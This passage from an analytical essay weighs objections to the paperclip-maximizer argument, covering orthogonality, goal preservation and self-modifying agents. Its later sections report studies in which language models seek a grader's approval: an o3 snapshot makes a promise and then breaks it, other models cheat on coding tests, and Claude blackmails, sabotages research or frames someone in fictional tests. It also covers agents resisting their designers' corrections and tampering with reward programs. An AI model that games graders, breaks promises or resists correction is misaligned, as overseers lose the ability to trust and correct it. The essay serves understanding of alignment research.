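Here *h* is the history so far, *h′* is the history one step later, and 𝔼 is an average over what might happen. *V* is the value of everything after that step, and γ discounts that value. The hedonistic agent scores the future with *u*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, the utility function it will have after acting. The realistic agent uses *u<sub>t</sub>*, the one it has now, and takes into account that it will later follow π<sub>*t*+1</sub>, the rule for choosing actions it will have after modifying itself.

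Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to install a utility function that gives every possible history the top score. Of the agents discussed here, only this one would readily give up making paperclips, but it would give up curing cancer just as readily, because it has no reason to prefer a sensible goal to one that any outcome satisfies.

They also prove that a realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that leave it acting optimally by its original utility function. A third kind of agent, the "ignorant" one, uses its current function but doesn't foresee that rewriting itself will change its later actions, so it might damage itself by accident. The proof about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Given that assumption, they call the good performance of such agents "nearly tautological". They also mention that if the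 designers got the original function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it, a drawback Sandberg's programmer would recognize.

The theorem supports Sandberg's claim that the machine wouldn't rewrite its goal, but doesn't show that it would make paperclips. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess for a reward and finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to the maximum. A realistic agent won't use the bug, but they note that their result doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the program gives the reward when the agent isn't winning.

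Sandberg's story also requires a machine whose model of the world includes itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare standard AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and doesn't suppose that the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions, so an agent like this couldn't properly consider rewriting its own software. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, doubt that a reward-seeking agent without a model of itself could become superintelligent, since it couldn't protect or improve its own hardware. They set such agents aside and assume a future design whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs.

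Researchers at MIRI have constructed reflective AIXI, a version that can treat its own actions as part of what it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, but they point out that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody knows how it would handle improving itself, which is the first thing Sandberg's machine does. His phrase "an architecture similar to" AIXI therefore covers at least two large changes: a utility function about the world and a model of the machine itself.

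### The remaining objections

Sandberg answers the other objections more briefly. To people who say such systems cannot be built, he replies that cut-down versions of AIXI already run and could in principle do the job, though so slowly that nobody need worry about those particular programs. (The running time of Hutter's time-limited agent doubles with every bit added to the longest program it considers.) Skeptics who think no formal system can be intelligent would still have to show that no sequence of signals to a printer could lead to disaster. To the objection that a more creative intelligence would beat the Paperclipper, Sandberg replies that it would have creative programs among those it simulates, but he admits that running all the useless ones too would put it at an enormous disadvantage. He thinks a Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an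 improvement, might overcome this. The AI would cooperate with others only if they could reliably reduce the number of clips and it had no way around them, so he worries most about a single AI that gets far ahead of everyone else. If one of its sub-programs managed to hack it, that program would probably be short and have no particular aim, and the machine would crash instead of acquiring a new goal. To the objection that nobody would be stupid enough to build it, he replies that plenty of people do obviously stupid things.

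In slides for a 2013 AI conference, Sandberg stated the worry more generally. He listed the hypothesis that "generic motivations are unfriendly", which he named after Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and described the problem of motivation as hard and understudied. He is more modest in the 2011 post, where he calls the Paperclipper a trivial "wizard's apprentice" case and values it because its structure is clear enough to analyze. He doesn't expect such an easily foreseen mistake to cause real harm, but he expects the actual cause to be not much more complex and to look obvious in retrospect.

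## Other replies and the points still in dispute

Sandberg stipulates that his machine scores outcomes by counting paperclips, and works out what such a machine would do. A critic can accept this and still doubt that a superintelligence would work this way. Perhaps real intelligence includes judging one's own goals, or perhaps the machines people train don't have a single settled goal. Other writers have tried to answer these doubts without relying on Sandberg's stipulation.

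### Whether intelligence includes judging ends

Müller and Cannon objected that the meaning of "intelligence" changes halfway through the argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Bostrom's 2012 paper, published nine years earlier, provides a basis for a reply. In it, he uses the word only in its instrumental sense and is willing to concede a lot about other kinds of rationality.

Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who, like Petersen's Hortense, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be an impeccable planner. Wanting only paperclips might likewise be irrational in some fuller sense, but the orthogonality thesis would survive because it concerns intelligence. Bostrom prefers a narrow sense of intelligence because it matters most for predicting what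 a system will do, and a system could fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful.

This answers the objection that the argument uses two notions of intelligence, provided that skill at planning is enough to make a machine dangerous. It probably is, if the skill is general enough. A machine that is good at predicting whatever affects the number of paperclips will predict that people can unplug it, and that their moral views might lead them to do so. It has to model those views, but it can do so without judging whether they are better than its own.

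A stricter critic than Müller and Cannon could still say that nobody can build a machine that plans this well but never questions its goals. That would be a claim about how minds work, and a definition can't refute it. AIXI's formula keeps planning and goals separate, but no computer can run AIXI, so it doesn't show that the two can be separated in a practical machine.

The narrow definition also makes the thesis less informative. If intelligence just means being good at pursuing goals, it isn't surprising that it can serve almost any goal. But the thesis still implies that we can't infer from a system's great intelligence that it would want something sensible.

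### Whether a reason would move the machine

Suppose that the machine does consider whether paperclips are worth making, and correctly concludes that they aren't. Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate action without some desire. If he was right, the machine could hold this belief and keep making paperclips. Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. He suggests other ways for it to be true:

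- The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever pull its moral beliefs have.
- It might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Its constitution might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

In Sandberg's scenario, the machine's sub-programs discover the moral truth, but the machine as a whole keeps pursuing its original goal. Bostrom's suggestions help explain how that could happen even if moral beliefs do motivate people.

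*The domain of orthogonality*, a post criticizing Bostrom, replies that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the range of possible minds. This seems right, because each of Bostrom's suggestions has a problem. The first requires a final goal that is both overwhelming and stable, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post on his later book, points out that he supposes only that a superintelligence *could* have such goals. The second leaves a gap in the understanding of a machine that is supposed to outthink us. The third is hard to assess, since it is difficult to imagine means-ends reasoning without something like a desire. So if moral knowledge motivated whoever had it, a paperclip maximizer would need either an overwhelming goal or a gap in its understanding. It would still be possible, but the claim that a superintelligence could have "more or less any"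 goal would be too strong.

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) tries to weaken the intuition behind the objection with a parable about a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can see that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles. It seems obvious to the Pebblesorters that a sufficiently clever machine would never build a heap of 8, while it seems obvious to us that the machine might know every prime number and have no interest in pebbles.

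Sandberg tells his story from the human side, where paperclips look silly and human concerns don't. The Pebblesorter parable lets the reader see both parties from outside. It can't show that human values are as arbitrary as prime heaps, and a moral realist will say they aren't. But it does show that the feeling that "any intelligent being would see this" is weak evidence, since the Pebblesorters would feel the same way.

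One objection is that a reflective Pebblesorter would stop sorting pebbles if it found no good reason for doing it, much as people spend years collecting stamps and then decide it was pointless. But stamp collectors decide this by comparing stamps with other things they value, such as money, friends and free time, and a paperclip maximizer has only one final goal. It might notice that this goal is arbitrary, but it would stop only if it cared about that.

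According to a 2013 LessWrong reply to an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument, programmers can't solve the problem by just telling the machine to do what we mean, even if it will eventually understand what that is. They have to give it its goal while it is still too limited to understand them. By the time it understands them perfectly, it already has a goal and uses its new understanding to pursue that. It could then work out exactly what the programmers should have written, but they can't ask it for the code before they have built it.

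In Sandberg's story, the programmer simply picks a bad goal. The reply adds that even a programmer who wanted to defer to the machine's later wisdom would have to specify which wisdom, and could get that wrong. But it assumes that people write the goal by hand before the machine understands much. Language models first learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text, and only then do developers train them to behave in particular ways. That makes it easier to specify what we want, though the model still has to end up pursuing it.

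Stuart Armstrong, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, started from the same point as Sandberg but tried to extend the argument to machines that someone could build. In his 2013 paper, which he announced in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, he first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical ideals such as AIXI and as physically possible systems. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Finally, he extends this claim to any superintelligence that humans could build directly or indirectly.

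The second step matters most to the silly-goal objection. Anyone who rejects it would have to explain why a rich and determined group could build a capable AI that pursues something else but not one that pursues paperclips. Human organizations already pursue aims that few of their members value for their own sake, and cleverer staff don't generally make them worse at it. But Armstrong's argument is about what people could build, so Goertzel, who thinks that such machines are possible in principle but very unlikely, could accept much of it.

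### Whether the machine would protect its goal

One objection is that a machine might start with a silly goal and lose it later. The usual reply comes from two papers that Steve Omohundro published in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including one to protect their goals from change. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason now to keep the goal from changing.

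Bostrom lists exceptional cases in which an agent might change its own goals. It might do so to become a more trustworthy partner, or because others care what its goals are, as in Sandberg's example of a God who gives paperclips as a reward. It might drop a part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Only this last exception resembles what the objectors have in mind, and it requires the machine to already care about having good values.

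Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing the ends themselves). Since the orthogonality thesis rules out relying on ends-rationality, any duty to keep a goal would have to come from means-rationality, which they argue imposes no such duty. An agent can take every means its goal requires while it has the goal. Once it abandons the goal, it no longer needs to take those means, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

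Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Refusing the cake goes against her old goal, but she no longer has that goal.

A critic in the LessWrong thread *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers with a different case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that her goal will vanish overnight unless she first presses a button that locks it in. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue and declines to do something necessary for it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They say that means-rationality normally forbids giving up something you will need later, but not when what you give up is the goal itself.

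This exception looks hard to justify for an agent that cares how things turn out. Another commenter draws much the same contrast as Everitt and colleagues do between realistic agents, which judge the future by their present values, and hedonistic agents, which judge it by their future values.

A hypothetical machine can make 100 paperclips a day for ten days. After the first day, it can switch to wanting and making staples at the same rate. A realistic machine gives 1,000 points to keeping its goal and 100 to switching, so it keeps its goal. A hedonistic machine gives both options 1,000 points, so it has no reason to prefer either. But if the hedonistic machine could instead switch to thumbtacks, at 500 a day, switching would score 100 + 9 × 500, or 4,600, and it would want to switch. It was indifferent between paperclips and staples only because it happened to make both at the same rate.

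Southan denies that the argument assumes a hedonistic agent, and says in the thread that abandoning a goal doesn't have to satisfy the agent, as long as it doesn't leave the agent dissatisfied. But the commenter who drew the contrast believes that people have tried to define agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals and haven't yet found a satisfactory way to do so.

Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Southan and colleagues don't predict that AIs will change their goals. The timing problem doesn't affect Sandberg's machine, because he specified that it judges the future by its present utility function. They challenge the broader claim that any rational agent, however alien, would have to choose this way. Even if they are right, a machine that could rationally abandon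 its paperclip goal would have no reason to adopt a wiser one.

Other philosophers have tested the same assumption. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to study the means that a wide range of desires would favor, and finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased toward preserving them. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence give us no reason to be scared. But Sharadin supposes that an intelligent agent could in principle want anything, so this criticism doesn't support the silly-goal objection either.

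### Whether trained systems have a fixed goal

In Sandberg's example, a programmer explicitly gives the AI the paperclip goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he had something else in mind. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on squiggle maximizers, he meant that people give an AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. In this version, nobody asks for paperclips, but they happen to score highest on the goal the AI ends up with.

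*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a small real example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. Both goals produced the same behavior in training, so they received the same reward.

On this reading, careful wording of the goal isn't enough to prevent the problem, which weakens Loosemore's reassurance about careful designers. But if nobody assigned the machine a utility function, we also can't assume, as Sandberg did, that it has one or that it pursues the same thing in every situation. A machine with several loosely connected aims might revise some of them in light of the others, as people do.

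Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. This is hard to tell from behavior alone, because a model with that goal will usually act like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend. Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well either, since the model may recognize the test.

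They therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers some feature *f* and an opposing authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

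where *R* is how often the model's work shows the feature, *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing authority. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Most of the features were matters of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers first tried the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right one, though it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

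They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences swapped, the rate was 9%. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%.

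The late snapshot already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so it didn't learn this from them. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

In one transcript the researchers selected, the model recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It reasons that an honest answer would fail the grader's unit tests, then makes a commitment and breaks it. Like the Paperclipper with its programmer, the model knows what its makers want and does something else. This is good evidence that understanding people's intentions is not enough to make a system follow them.

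The results are weaker evidence that the model has a final goal like the Paperclipper's, because Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, which can vary between situations. Their o3 results come from one training run, and they mostly used short, simple tasks. They did find the same pattern in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

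Training can also improve how a model behaves, and it seems to help if the training examples include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

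They got a similar improvement from a much smaller and less similar set of examples, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma instead of being tempted itself. This set contained 3 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, compared with about 85 million in their largest set of temptations. It was important to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, because without that step the misbehavior rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

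The researchers chose the reasons, and training adjusted Claude until it produced similar ones. Someone sympathetic to Kant might take this as a sign that reasons can change a machine's goals, but nobody presented Claude with an argument and watched it give up a goal. The researchers could presumably have trained it on eloquent reasons for making paperclips, and these experiments don't show whether good reasons would have worked better than bad ones.

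Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. These results look more like a set of dispositions that depend partly on which character the model takes itself to be than like a single utility function. Goertzel's picture of goals that shift as a system develops fits them better than Sandberg's does.

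A superintelligence might not stay like this. If it could rewrite itself, it might make its aims more consistent, and neither study shows which aims would remain. In both studies, the researchers decided what the model would learn next. A direct test of the silly-goal objection would need a model that had come to pursue something pointless, could recognize that it was pointless, and could choose its own further training. Even then, a model that gave up its goal might do so because of its earlier training on human writing, in which people often decide that money or fame wasn't worth pursuing. A machine that had learned only to make paperclips might not give up its goal.
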